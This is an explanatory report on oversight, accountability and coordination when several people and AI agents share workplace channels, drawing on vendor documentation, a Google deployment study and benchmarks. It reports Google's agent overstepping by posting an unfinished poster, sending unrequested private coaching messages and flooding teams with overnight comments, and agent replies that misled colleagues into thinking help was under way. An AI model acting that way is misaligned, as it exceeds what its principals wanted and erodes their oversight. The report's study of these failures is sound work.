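# Oversight and accountability when people and AI agents work in shared channels

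## How people and AI agents share a workspace

An AI agent is a language-model system that plans and takes actions through software tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers in text. If a customer writes that a parcel never came, the chatbot explains the refund policy, while an agent connected to the right systems looks up the order, issues the refund and emails the customer. Since 2025, companies have been putting agents into the chat channels, documents, code repositories and task lists where their staff already work. A shared workspace is any such place where several people and one or more agents read, write and act.

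In a private chat with an agent, one person fills almost every role. She makes the request, the agent works with her accounts, and she reads the result and notices if it is wrong. In a channel, several people share those roles. One member asks, another adds a condition, an administrator chose months ago which systems the agent can reach, and everybody reads the answer. Cat Wu, a head of product at the AI company Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company's earlier tools were "very single player", whereas in a channel "everyone can jump in, engage, and steer it in the right direction".

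This report distinguishes five roles that people can hold in relation to a shared agent. A principal is a person whose instructions the agent is supposed to serve, and a shared agent has several. The requester is the person whose message started a particular piece of work. An approver allows or refuses an action that the agent has proposed. The owner has technical control over the agent (its settings, credentials and removal), and the sponsor answers for its business purpose and continued use. One person can hold two or three of these roles, but different people may hold each one.

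### The path of a request

Anthropic sells an agent called Claude Tag that works inside Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic's example follows one task through an imaginary channel of 19 people. At 9:02 Jordan tags the agent and asks what is still open before a product launch. The agent acknowledges the message, reads 14 threads, checks them against the launch plan in a shared drive and drafts a summary. At 9:06 Sam, who did not start the task, replies in the same thread that the summary should also include last week's vendor quotes. At 9:08 the agent posts the full status, which lists eight items as closed and three as open.

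Six minutes, two people, one answer. The steps underneath are worth taking slowly, because each of them can go wrong in its own way.

An agent usually starts work when someone mentions it by typing @ and its name. An emoji reaction can also be the trigger. In Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, Slack's chief product officer, Jaime DeLanghe, describes a channel of hers where a reaction adds an item to a list and an agent picks up the task. Claude Tag can also run on a schedule, watch a channel, or respond to changes in a code repository. In those cases, nobody types a request when the work begins, though someone set up the trigger earlier.

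Claude Tag then gathers context by reading its own thread and the channel's history, including pinned items. It can also search for messages in public channels it has not joined. If someone tags the agent partway into an existing thread, it receives only part of the thread, without other bots' replies. The agent may therefore miss an instruction that every person in the thread can see, and Anthropic advises people to restate anything critical in long threads.

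For longer jobs, Claude Tag then posts a checklist and ticks items off as it goes. Slack's *Agent design*, a guide for developers, recommends this kind of display, with each step kept to one short phrase and no paragraph of reasoning. This makes the plan readable at a glance, but a colleague who looks in can see which step the agent is on and learn very little about why it chose that step.

The agent carries out its plan through tool calls, which are structured instructions from the model to other programs, such as a database query, a payment or an outgoing email. Claude Tag does its computing in a separate sandbox, an isolated temporary machine, for each thread, and reaches company systems through connections that an administrator has set up. A tool call may have to pass an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person's decision before it acts. Slack asks developers to require explicit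 confirmation, with a preview, for actions with real-world effects such as creating, sending or deleting content. It also warns that confirming everything "trains users to click through without reading".

Finally, the agent posts its result in the thread. The result may be an answer, a document or a chart. For code, it is usually a draft pull request, which is a proposed change awaiting review. The sandbox disappears a few minutes later, but the thread stays. A new reply starts the loop again in a fresh sandbox, so a request has no firm end.

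### Three ways to share a channel

A personal assistant works for one person, even when she uses it in front of her colleagues. It typically has delegated access, meaning it acts with that user's permissions. She has some control over who sees the exchange. In Slack, for example, a member can add an agent to a channel and talk to it either in view of everyone there or in messages only she can see.

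A team agent, of which Claude Tag is the clearest example, serves the whole channel. *Introducing Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one Claude per channel "that interacts with everyone", so a colleague can pick up the conversation where the last person left off. Such an agent acts through service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person, and an administrator sets its scope, meaning the data and actions it may use in that channel. According to a table in Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, the company's personal tools use your own access and "just you" see the work, whereas Claude Tag uses the team's access and the team can see the work.

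Several agents can also work alongside people, each with its own job. This requires handoffs, in which a person or agent passes a task, or part of one, to another agent. On a Monday morning, for example, DeLanghe finds a daily briefing, a recap of last week's product workshops, a report on AI developments and a rewritten biography, all prepared by agents. She reviews the work, makes decisions and hands it back, so every handoff in this cycle is to or from a person. Handoffs directly between agents are less settled, and Slack tells developers that these patterns are "still being defined and under exploration".

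These arrangements are not strictly separate. Claude Tag can use a member's personal connections in a channel for that member's own tasks, once she has allowed it, so the same agent in the same channel may be a team agent and, minutes later, one person's assistant.

### What companies offered by late 2026

Slackbot, Slack's own agent, works most like a private chat. A user talks to it one-to-one, in the main window or in a pane beside a channel, and Slack lists those sessions in the same tab as sessions with all other agents. DeLanghe says thousands of Salesforce employees belong to a channel for trading tips on using Slackbot.

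Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, documentation for a preview programme, describes an "agentic user", an account marked as an agent's that can have its own mailbox and file storage and that appears in the organisational chart. Colleagues can @mention it in a document or in Teams, Microsoft's chat service. The account has no password, and deleting the agent also deletes the account. The agent can act under its own identity or on behalf of a user. Agent 365, the platform for registering and monitoring agents, launched in May 2026, and by 17 November Microsoft (2026) counted more than 50 million registered agents. The registry also includes agents from other vendors' platforms, and an agent can be registered without working in a channel or doing much at all.

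Claude Tag followed on 23 June 2026 as a beta for business customers, and Anthropic still labelled it a public beta in early December. By default, anyone in the connected Slack workspace can tag it in a channel without a Claude subscription, according to Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*, but an administrator can restrict who can tag it. According to Anthropic's own figure at launch, 65% of its product team's code came from an internal version.

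On 20 August Slack introduced code channels, temporary channels where a team and an agent work on one coding task. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) lists agents from Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub and Vercel among those available at launch. Everyone in the channel can see the code changes, previews and a running plan. In a demonstration, a designer added a design file mid-task and the agent incorporated it into the result. Jeff Wang of Cognition said that a person still has to approve every merge, the step that adds new code to the product, but he suspected that within about a year "it's just going to go through automatically".

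Two more large entrants arrived in the autumn. On 29 September, OpenAI opened ChatGPT as "a shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate" (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). The main feature is ChatGPT Space, a hub where coworkers and their personal agents, called Dots, share files and edit documents together. It began on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and later reached the $20-a-month Plus plan, at first without Dots (Engadget, *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users*). ChatGPT is also coming to existing channels in Slack and Microsoft Teams (Holt, *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*, 2026).

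Microsoft presented Copilot Workspaces on 17 November. *Nadella Puts AI at the Center of Workplace Collaboration* (Davis, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the need for "a true multiplayer form factor" in which people and their agents pursue a common goal. The same day, the company began rolling out Autopilot to early-access customers (Spataro, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, 2026). Autopilot is a personal agent that can watch Teams channels and follow up on emails without a prompt. *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l'agente che lavora senza prompt* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) reports that each Autopilot has its own directory identity and a named person in charge of it, and that employees will soon be able to bring theirs into a Workspace. The personal agent will then be one of several agents in that Workspace.

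Nearly all public information about these products comes from the firms that sell them. Their documentation is good evidence of how a feature is supposed to behave, but not of how well it works for teams.

### The example channel

The following channel is invented, and so are the people in it.

A company has a refunds channel with 12 members, 8 of whom may see payment records. Dev, an administrator, set up the agent that works there. Ana, the finance lead, writes in the channel that refunds are on hold until Friday. Two hours later Ben, from support, asks the agent to refund the customers hit by a billing fault. The agent hands the payments to a second agent. Chloe receives a short summary of what is about to happen and approves it. 340 customers get their money back twice.

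Ben is the requester, Chloe the approver and Dev the owner. Ana was addressing her colleagues, not the agent, but her message was an instruction about the kind of action the agent was about to take. She is as much a principal as Ben.

None of the steps was unusual. Support staff ask for refunds every day, and an approver who reads a short summary approves what it contains. If Ben had used a private chat, the refunds might still have gone out, because the agent might not have had access to Ana's message there. They went out even though the hold and the request were in the same channel.

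### Oversight, accountability, responsibility and liability

People use these four words almost interchangeably after something like the double refund, and the confusion has practical costs.

Oversight is the ability of people to understand, direct, stop and correct what an agent does while the work is going on. It depends mostly on information, time and controls. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain an outcome afterwards and bear its consequences.

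Responsibility attaches to a particular task or decision. Chloe was responsible for her approval, Dev for the settings he chose, and Ben for what he asked. Responsibility can be divided among many people without anyone being accountable for the whole, which is a common reason a mixed team can offer many partial explanations but no complete one. Legal liability is an obligation that a court or regulator can enforce, such as paying compensation or a fine. It may differ from the company's internal view of who was at fault. A customer with a complaint about the refund will normally take it to the company, whichever employee was responsible.

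The agent can be a cause of the outcome, even the main one, and can produce an explanation on request. But it has no job or money to lose, so it cannot bear consequences and, on these definitions, cannot be accountable.

Oversight and accountability can each exist without the other. A company may hold a manager accountable for an agent she cannot stop, and her colleagues will then blame her for something she could not prevent. Or it may give everyone in the channel a Stop button without making anyone responsible for using it.

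### What the channel changes

Four differences between a private chat and a channel lie behind most of the trouble with shared agents.

Several people can instruct the same agent, and they may disagree. With Claude Tag, anyone in the channel can redirect a running task by replying, and Anthropic stresses that this is not reserved for the person who started it. A channel thread also has a Stop button, and the agent posts a line naming whoever pressed it. This open access is convenient when people want the same thing, but it doesn't settle whose instructions prevail when they disagree. When someone in a thread has Claude Tag post a message in another channel, the attribution line names whoever last addressed the agent in that thread, so a task one person started can go out under another person's name.

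Members of the refunds channel have different permissions. Slack tells developers that an agent should not use information that the person asking could not open on her own. That rule covers the asker's permissions but not those of the other people in the channel. If one of the eight cleared members asks for the affected customers' payment details and the agent answers in the thread, the other four can read them too. Slack's guide addresses this separately, advising that agents in channels be "audience-aware" and send private information only through direct messages, private channels or messages that a single person can see. Claude Tag's administrators grant access to the channel rather than to each person, so everyone in the channel has the same access through the agent. If Dev had connected payment records to such an agent, being in the channel would in effect be permission to see them,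 and keeping them from the four uncleared members would require a different control.

Claude Tag keeps persistent notes for each channel. It saves some when a member tells it to remember something and others, such as decisions the channel made, on its own initiative. Anyone in the channel can read and change these notes, so one member's correction or mistake can shape the answers that everyone else gets later. In its June launch announcement, Anthropic promised that an agent's memories would stay within the channels that administrators defined, but the later documentation describes a second set of notes, which covers matters like organisation-wide conventions. The agent can write these notes from any public channel and reads them in every channel of the workspace, including private ones. If a public channel later becomes private, the workspace notes saved from it stay shared until someone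 with sufficient rights deletes them.

In Slack, a person who wants to withdraw an instruction to Claude Tag has to say so in a new message. Anthropic explains that Claude Tag is not notified when someone deletes a reply, and it keeps the version it has already read. When someone edits a message, Claude Tag receives the change only as a note showing both the old and the new wording.

Agents can keep working after the requester has left, and vendors promote this. Anthropic invites users to set a task and turn to other things, and describes an agent that schedules tasks for itself and pursues a project over hours or days. Wang, of Cognition, expects everybody to be "working on like dozens of agents at a time", but a person's capacity to pay attention does not grow with the number of agents. Slack sends no notification when a message is edited, so an agent can update a checklist through a dozen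 steps while the thread looks unchanged to anyone who has not opened it. Slack does offer a list of agent sessions, with a filter for those marked "Needs attention", which helps people who think to check it. In the refunds channel, Ben knew which customers he meant, but nothing required him to be at his screen when the summary reached Chloe.

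## How mixed teams coordinate, and where it breaks down

Ana's one-line message in the refunds channel contained only the refund hold and its end date. Her colleagues understood more because they knew that the finance lead decides on refund holds, that a hold she announced two hours earlier still stands, and that anyone who asks for refunds the same afternoon has probably missed it. An agent reading the same channel may have very little of this knowledge about teammates and their work.

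### What human teams rely on

One name for this background is team situation awareness. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of it. Teammates notice the facts that matter to the task, understand them in compatible ways, and have similar expectations about what will happen next. They do this through a shared mental model, a rough common picture of the task, the roles and the likely problems. Their pictures don't have to be identical. Ben can do his job without knowing how finance reconciles its accounts, as long as he knows that Ana does and when to ask her.

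People keep their shared understanding up to date by talking, often in brief exchanges that nobody would call work, such as a question about which batch of customers somebody means, a thumbs-up, or a "wait, I thought we'd dropped that". *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research paper (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), cites a comparison by Shaikh and colleagues (2024) in which language models writing turns of dialogue produced fewer of these checks and acknowledgements than people did. The models appeared to write as if common ground already existed.

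Human teams usually coordinate better with practice. Lou and colleagues doubt that the same holds with agents, because a model update, a new system prompt or an extra tool can change how an agent behaves, sometimes without its users' knowledge. Their paper is a theoretical commentary about one person and one agent, with no new data, but the problem can easily arise in practice. The agent's configuration changed during *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of an agentic teammate in 17 student teams.

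In a shared channel, the background knowledge is mostly knowing who is doing what, which documents are current, and what participants may say where. An agent can read every word correctly and still get any of these wrong.

### An agent in more than 20 Google teams

Most studies of AI "teammates" put strangers in a laboratory for an hour or so. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) instead examines existing teams at Google. The company placed an agent, which the paper calls Team Agent, in more than 20 teams, including research, product and technical support teams. Each team's copy had its own service account and memory, and an administrator chose which folders and documents it could open by default. The agent answered when someone tagged it, and it also acted unprompted, filing bugs based on chat discussions, scheduling meetings, creating documents and privately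 messaging people about how they were talking to one another. Over five months, the teams and the agent produced more than 41,000 conversational turns, and the agent gave more than 11,000 responses.

In June and July 2026, three of the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 of the teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the 17 were software engineers. Four had used the agent for five months, and another four for a week.

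The findings come from interviews with 17 people, and the 41,000 turns describe only the size of the deployment. The researchers did not check these self-reports against the logs, and several of the most striking incidents rest on one person's account. The researchers also deliberately recruited both people who liked the agent and people who didn't. That is a sensible way to find out what can happen, but it means the balance of opinion among the 17 does not indicate the balance across the teams. The study also took place at a single technology company whose staff are unusually willing to try new AI.

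Some of the agent's developers co-wrote the paper. The interviewers joined after the deployment, controlled the recruitment and analysis, and gave the developers only final insights and anonymised quotations. The developers reviewed the finished paper and supplied technical details. This separation is a reasonable safeguard, and the findings are hardly favourable to the product, but everyone involved had the same employer. The study is good evidence that certain failures occur in working teams, but not of how often they occur.

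The agent did some things well. One participant called it a "lifesaver". Another participant's design document was lost in the chat for a month, until a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document, received that one and approved it. In a channel of 1,500 people, the agent nudged two members who were monopolising the conversation to move to a side thread. It also found a bug by a route that one participant thought no human would have tried. These tasks mostly involved searching and counting. By participants' accounts, the agent did much worse when it had to judge what a message or file meant to the people who made it.

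### Which document counts

Shared folders fill up with drafts, abandoned plans and meeting notes. People can tell which file is current because they were there when the plan changed or know whom to ask. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current and authoritative. It brought stale or speculative notes into active discussions, and one participant recalled that it talked about them "like it's the law of the land".

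The agent also compared versions of documents and reported edits as contradictions. One morning several developers arrived to find many notifications about comments it had left overnight, and dealing with these took them away from their normal work. At other times it turned loose brainstorming into documents that nobody had asked for or opened. Those documents presumably joined the folder of files it treated as current.

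An obvious remedy is to write more down in a form that agents can use, but this helped less than one might hope in two groups that Lindley and colleagues studied. The researchers' own working environment, the Assembly, held goals, specifications and transcripts of 186 meetings. Agents consulted the goals and specifications first, but the team often didn't update those files as its thinking changed in meetings and in sessions with agents. An agent could therefore follow its instructions faithfully and still pursue an intention the team no longer held.

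The other group, a small scientific team, had a different problem. Its agent asked members structured questions one at a time before starting an analysis, and once a question drew three different answers from three people. It was useful to find that disagreement before the work started. But the files left out much of the discussion that settled such disagreements, and when one member later passed agent-written code to another, the recipient often got the code without the reasons behind it.

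Lindley and colleagues also studied a machine-learning team that coordinated mainly through regular meetings and kept no single up-to-date record between them. Seven members described how their interpretations diverged between meetings. Agents made this worse by increasing the team's output, which widened the gap between what the team had produced and what any one person understood.

Lindley and colleagues studied small cases, one of them their own workplace, and say they have not yet tested the framework they build on them. Their diagnosis still fits the Google incidents well. The agents had no information about a document's *status*, meaning whether a goal is still current, whether the team has committed to a plan or only proposed it, and whether anybody has verified a piece of evidence. Status is hard to record because it changes over time and can differ from one person to the next. A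 statistician may regard a result as unverified when the engineer beside her has already started relying on it.

Ana's hold has the same weakness. It expires on Friday, but her message will look the same afterward. If the agent treats every message as current, it will keep blocking refunds the following week, but if it ignores old messages, it will pay refunds during the hold.

### Who is on the job

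An organisation chart shows who works where, but it is a poor guide to who does a given task. Team Agent tagged the vice-president of one participant's team in 16 engineering bugs. The vice-president did belong to that part of the company, but every human on the team knew that executives don't fix bugs.

Colleagues use emoji reactions to show that they have seen a message or dealt with it. One participant said that when the agent added reactions in the middle of a conversation, people had to work out what they meant. The agent also interrupted lively discussions to suggest that the people involved meet. Another participant noticed that someone then had to turn down a meeting that neither they nor their colleague had wanted.

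The incident with the most serious implications for oversight involved requests for help in a team chat. People post problems there partly so that whoever is free will pick them up. One participant told the researchers that this had stopped working when the agent replied first, and called the result a "bystander effect": "people don't actually say anything now because they assume someone is handling it". Only the agent had responded, and it wasn't helping.

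The phrase "diffusion of responsibility" comes from social psychology and means that each person feels less obliged to act because others could. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students join a discussion over an intercom, each alone in a room. During the discussion, one of the voices appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62% with one other supposed listener and 31% with four. Darley and Latané favoured diffusion of responsibility as the explanation.

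In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) later pooled more than 100 results and found that the presence of others reduced helping overall, but less so when the emergency was clearly dangerous. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and help became more likely as the number of bystanders grew. A larger crowd can be more likely to include someone who helps even if each person in it is less likely to act.

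These findings probably carry over to an agent in a channel less than the borrowed name suggests. The students in the intercom experiment heard nobody respond and had to guess what the others would do, whereas the Google employees saw a response and reasonably but wrongly concluded that help was on its way. That is closer to being misled by a false signal than to diffusion of responsibility, although the two may add up in a large channel. Colleagues also know each other and will meet again, unlike strangers on a street, and a stuck piece of software is rarely an emergency.

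The two explanations call for different remedies. If responsibility is diffuse, a team needs to name someone responsible. If the agent's reply misleads people, it may be enough for the reply to state that no person has taken the problem on. Nobody appears to have tested either remedy in a workplace channel, or established that the effect exists beyond the one account. Researchers could use Google's logs to compare how often, and how quickly, people answered requests for help with and without an earlier reply from the agent. Qadri and colleagues suggest using logs for this general kind of question in future work.

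Suppose the agent in the refunds channel answers Ben within seconds that it is working on the refunds. A colleague who remembers the hold now has a reason to keep quiet, because the request looks accepted and somebody may have settled the hold with Ana.

### What may be said where

One of the Google participants had a half-finished poster in the team folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the participant replied that it looked good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted the link. The whole team could already open the folder, so the link gave them no new access. But people who share a folder generally understand that the author decides when to show unfinished work, and the participant's reply meant that the poster wasn't ready to be shown yet.

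Google's developers had tried to prevent the worst disclosures with a firm rule that kept private conversations with the agent out of its context for the group. The rule protected people but made the agent less useful. One participant compared the agent with a good programme manager, who hears things privately and acts on them in the group without repeating them. Another pointed out that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information was for the team and which was for the wider organisation. If experienced staff find that hard, an administrator would probably struggle to capture the distinction in a setting.

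The agent's memory raised concerns about confidentiality because some teams used a single copy of the agent across several chats, including channels for team leads only. One participant worried that something the agent learned in a space of 20 people might turn up in one of 1,500. The participant wasn't describing an actual leak, but people acted on the concern. One described moving sensitive conversations about hiring to side channels where the agent couldn't read them. Another had switched to a private chat to preserve some autonomy.

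Some participants also felt watched. "It feels like big brother," one said. The agent's coaching function made this worse, since it sent people private messages about their tone and didn't always recognise jokes. It criticised the language and mood of one sarcastic remark. One participant now felt they had to be "super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints, and another wondered whether the team was using its chat less, though nobody measured this.

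Qadri and colleagues observe that the agent collected and stored data in much the same way as the email and chat software the staff already used. The change seems to be that the system collecting the data now also sent messages of its own. To address consent, the designers had every team member sign an agreement before the agent joined, provided the tag #NoAgent to keep it from reading a message or document, and limited its unprompted private messages to people on a list. Even so, one participant didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to receive such messages. Team members can be unaware of a suitable control that is already in their team's settings.

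When people move their conversations out of a shared channel, those who remain lose access to information. If Ana had moved her conversations about payments to a private chat because the agent made her uncomfortable, her hold might never have appeared in the refunds channel. In that case, the agent, Ben and Chloe would all have missed the one message that could have stopped the agent.

The loss also affects how mistakes are found. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) draws on complete transcripts of three experiments in which one scientist worked with several agents. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant. These figures don't transfer directly to a channel of 12 people, because they count agents as participants and there was only one scientist. They suggest that correcting an error often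 takes one party to notice the problem and another to fix it, which is harder when the parties are in different rooms.

### Experiments with people

Interviews can show how coordination fails, but finding out whether teams with an agent do better or worse overall requires a comparison group.

In a randomised experiment in October 2024, Ju and Aral (2025, *Collaborating with AI Agents*) paired 2,234 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, with either another person or an agent built on OpenAI's gpt-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace with a chat panel. The agent could send messages, edit the text and choose or generate images, as a human partner could, but only people could submit an ad. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had, though 94.5% of those working with the agent guessed correctly.

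People working with an agent submitted 50% more ads per worker than people in human pairs, but human pairs still produced more ads in total because each had two workers. Independent raters scored the text from human–AI teams about 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the images about 0.14 points lower. The ads from human–AI teams also resembled one another more.

Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they received about 4.9 million impressions. Ads from the two kinds of team showed no significant overall difference in click-through rate, cost per click or viewing time. The "field experiment" in the paper's subtitle refers to this test of the ads in a real market. The people who made the ads, however, were paid online participants who worked with a stranger or an agent for less than an hour.

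The records of how the pairs worked are more relevant to shared channels. Compared with people in human pairs, people paired with an agent sent 56% more messages, made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, and left more of the writing to their partner (58% against 50%). A larger share of their messages concerned the task, and a smaller share was social. More social talk went with higher output in human pairs, but with lower output and lower-rated ads in pairs with an agent. These are correlations, since nobody was assigned to talk more or less socially. People who are comfortable with AI may write more directly and also do better work.

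If the pattern holds, though, a person writing in a mixed channel addresses agents and colleagues at once, so colleagues who work better with a little small talk also see the brisk orders that suit an agent. Ju and Aral's study could not show what happens then, because each person had only one partner.

Two other randomised experiments studied people in their actual jobs. *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, who worked on real product problems alone or in teams, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it, but the trial tested AI as an aid and did not place an agent in a team's channel. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an August 2024 trial at the Chinese company Alibaba, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Workers in the treatment group supervised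 an agent on the chats it was eligible to handle and answered the rest themselves. Much real oversight is similar, but the trial did not test what happens when several people can see the same agent and each may think that another is watching it.

### Adding members, then adding structure

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) varied the size of the team, but it simulated the human members with DeepSeek V3.2, the same language model the agent used. Each team had to answer an archaeological question from data tables. The researchers ran 38 such tasks three times in each of 13 set-ups, for a total of 1,482 sessions.

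The agent worked alone, with one simulated colleague, or with two. One kind of colleague was told to think like a data analyst and check variables and calculations. The other was told to think like a researcher and check whether the answer fitted the question and the evidence. In the basic set-up, the agent and its colleagues shared a workspace and could send messages, but none of them had been assigned responsibilities.

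The researchers then added two kinds of structure. The first was *shared memory*, in which the team began by writing down who knew what, who was responsible for what, how to proceed and what evidence the answer would need. The second was *approval gates*, which required a designated approver to sign off on certain actions. In the full version, the team used its shared memory to choose the gates and the approvers. In a simpler version, the researchers assigned approvers in advance by type of action.

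The agent on its own scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams scored as follows in the results of Kotalwar and colleagues:

| Structure | Agent + analyst | Agent + researcher | Agent + both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared workspace only | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Shared memory only | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Approvers assigned in advance | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Shared memory and approvers chosen by the team | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

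Without structure, adding colleagues did not help, and the three-member team, which had the most expertise, did worst. It exchanged about six messages per session, against 3.5 in the two-member teams, and its simulated humans did more work, but the useful contributions weren't used in the answer. In one session, an agent with a single colleague, a simulated analyst, had to find the century in which copper first peaked. The analyst asked for broader evidence and for a check that the answer matched the question. The agent kept to its own method and answered the 9th century BCE, but the correct answer was the 35th. Under the full structure, the analyst's check came before the calculation, and the team submitted a supported answer.

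With both shared memory and chosen approvers, the three-member team's score rose by 0.13, from 0.63 to 0.76, while the two-member teams gained only 0.03 and 0.05. Neither component alone came close to the combined result in the three-member team. This fits the paper's explanation that shared memory helps a team decide who should check something and the approval gate ensures the check happens.

The standard errors are between 0.05 and 0.07, so the small gains could easily be noise. Even the gain of 0.13 is only about 1.7 standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent. Both set-ups faced the same tasks, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but the paper doesn't include one. The best team scored only 0.05 higher than the lone agent and used 18 messages per session. The experiment is better evidence that structure rescues a badly coordinated team than that a well-structured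 team beats an agent working alone.

Another limitation is that the colleagues were simulated, so they don't get bored, take offence at an agent or move to a private chat. A simulated approver also has time for every request, which a real one doesn't once requests pile up. Kotalwar and colleagues rightly present the work as a way to find ideas worth testing on people.

The idea suits the refunds channel well. If its members had written down that Ana approves refunds above a certain amount, the summary would have gone to her instead of Chloe. Ana would have known about the hold even if the agent had never connected her message with Ben's request. But someone has to keep such a list up to date. The simulated teams fixed their shared memory before the task began and never changed it, so the experiment did not test what happens when the list is out of date, such as when Ana is on leave but still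 listed as the approver.

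## When several people instruct the same agent

A list of who makes which decisions helps only if the agent can match each message to the right person on the list. In the refunds channel, Ben's later request conflicted with Ana's hold. A human assistant would probably ask Ben whether he had seen the hold. A language model may also detect the contradiction, but its developers trained it mostly on conversations with one person at a time.

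### One user by design

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role. The system and developer roles hold standing instructions from the company that makes the model and the company that builds a product on it. The user role holds what a person types, the assistant role holds the model's replies, and the tool role holds data from other programs. OpenAI trains its models to rank these roles when instructions conflict, with system first, then developer, user and tool. Under this ranking, a shop's chatbot should follow the shop's rules when a customer asks it to break them, but the ranking doesn't resolve conflicting instructions from Ana and Ben, because both are users.

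Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also sorts principals by type. Anthropic generally gets the most trust, followed by operators (the businesses that build on the model) and then users. An operator can tell the model to trust what users say about their jobs. Dev could presumably also state in the agent's instructions that Ana decides on refund holds, but he would have to think of this beforehand, and the model would have to apply the rule to names inside a block of text.

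When an interface has only one user role, products usually put each speaker's name next to their words and send everything as one user message. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, contrast this with a format that would give each person a separate role. None of the interfaces they tested offered such a format.

Training reinforces the assumption of a single user. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate one good response to each conversation. In the next stage, people typically compare pairs of responses, and a second model trained on their preferences gives each response a single score, which the chat model learns to raise. A reply that delights Ben but overrides Ana gets one score, which doesn't record that it affected them differently. Nothing in this process requires the model to track who holds what authority, though it can still learn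 from ordinary text that finance leads make decisions about money.

Another complication is that Ben tagged the agent and Ana didn't. If the agent fetched the channel's history with a tool, her message may have reached the model as tool output. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's equivalent of Anthropic's document, instructions in tool output have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. Anthropic likewise wants its models to treat such instructions as information. The rule is a sensible defence against strangers who plant commands in documents, but here it could reduce Ana's hold to background information while Ben's request keeps the full authority of a user. The agent could still take the hold into account as a fact about the company. Whether the problem arises depends on how each product passes the thread to the model.

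### The problem in formal terms

Economists use the term principal–agent problem for the difficulties that arise when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. An agent with one principal can in theory rank its possible actions by how well they serve that person and choose the best, but when it has several principals, an action that helps one may harm another.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) examines this situation for a machine that learns what people want from their behaviour and then acts for them. When the machine serves one person, the two share the same goal. When it serves several people with different preferences, it cannot satisfy everyone perfectly, and each person may gain by misrepresenting what she wants, as office workers sometimes do by marking every request urgent.

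In the notation of Yang and colleagues, with the sum written out, the shared agent's choice is

$$\max_{a}\; \big[\, w_1 U_1(a; C_1, p_1) + \dots + w_N U_N(a; C_N, p_N) \,\big] \quad \text{where } a \text{ must lie in } \mathcal{F}(C^{\text{share}}, \Pi)$$

- $a$ is one action that the agent could take, such as a reply, a tool call or a decision to disclose something.
- $N$ is the number of users, who are numbered from 1 to $N$, and $i$ below stands for any one of them.
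- $U_i$ is the utility of the action for user $i$, which combines success at the task, privacy and personal preferences.
- $C_i$ is that user's private context, meaning her own background information, and $p_i$ is her level of authority.
- $w_i$ is the weight on her utility. It cannot be negative, and it comes from outside the model.
- $C^{\text{share}}$ is the information that the users share with the agent and one another, and $\Pi$ (a capital pi) is the explicit policy the agent must follow.
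- $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions that remain permissible under that policy and that shared information.

The agent rules out every action that the policy forbids, adds up the weighted benefits of each remaining action, and picks the one with the highest total. The policy contains two kinds of hard rule. Precedence rules forbid the agent from satisfying a lower-authority request at the expense of a conflicting higher-authority one. Access rules limit who may learn what is in each person's private context.

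Precedence needs a hard rule as well as a weight. Suppose, for illustration, that Ana has a weight of 3 and Ben a weight of 1. Paying the refunds now is worth 10 to Ben and −2 to Ana, and waiting is worth 0 to both. The weighted total for paying is 10 − 6 = 4, so the agent pays despite Ana's greater weight. Ben could also raise the total by exaggerating how badly he needs the refunds. A precedence rule in Ana's favour removes payment from the agent's options, however much Ben wants it.

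The formula does not specify who sets the weights or who writes the policy. Yang and colleagues fixed both in advance for their experiments. They tested whether models follow explicit rules about several people, and left the harder task of weighing people's competing interests to future work.

### Three tests of a shared agent

Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, puts 26 models through three tasks with simulated users.

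The first task tests instruction following. Between 2 and 10 people make requests at once, each with a stated level of authority. Under the prompt's rules, the higher level takes priority in any conflict. Chief executives sit at level 9 or 10, team leads at 6 and interns at 1. The model first chooses which requests to accept. Yang and colleagues score that choice with $F_1$, which is twice the number of correctly accepted requests divided by the number the model accepted plus the number it should have accepted. If a model should accept four requests and accepts five, three of them correctly, it scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 4), or about 0.67. Separate scenarios test whether the model carries out the instructions that apply. The score is the share of requirements the model meets, and each requirement is one that a program can check, such as a word limit.

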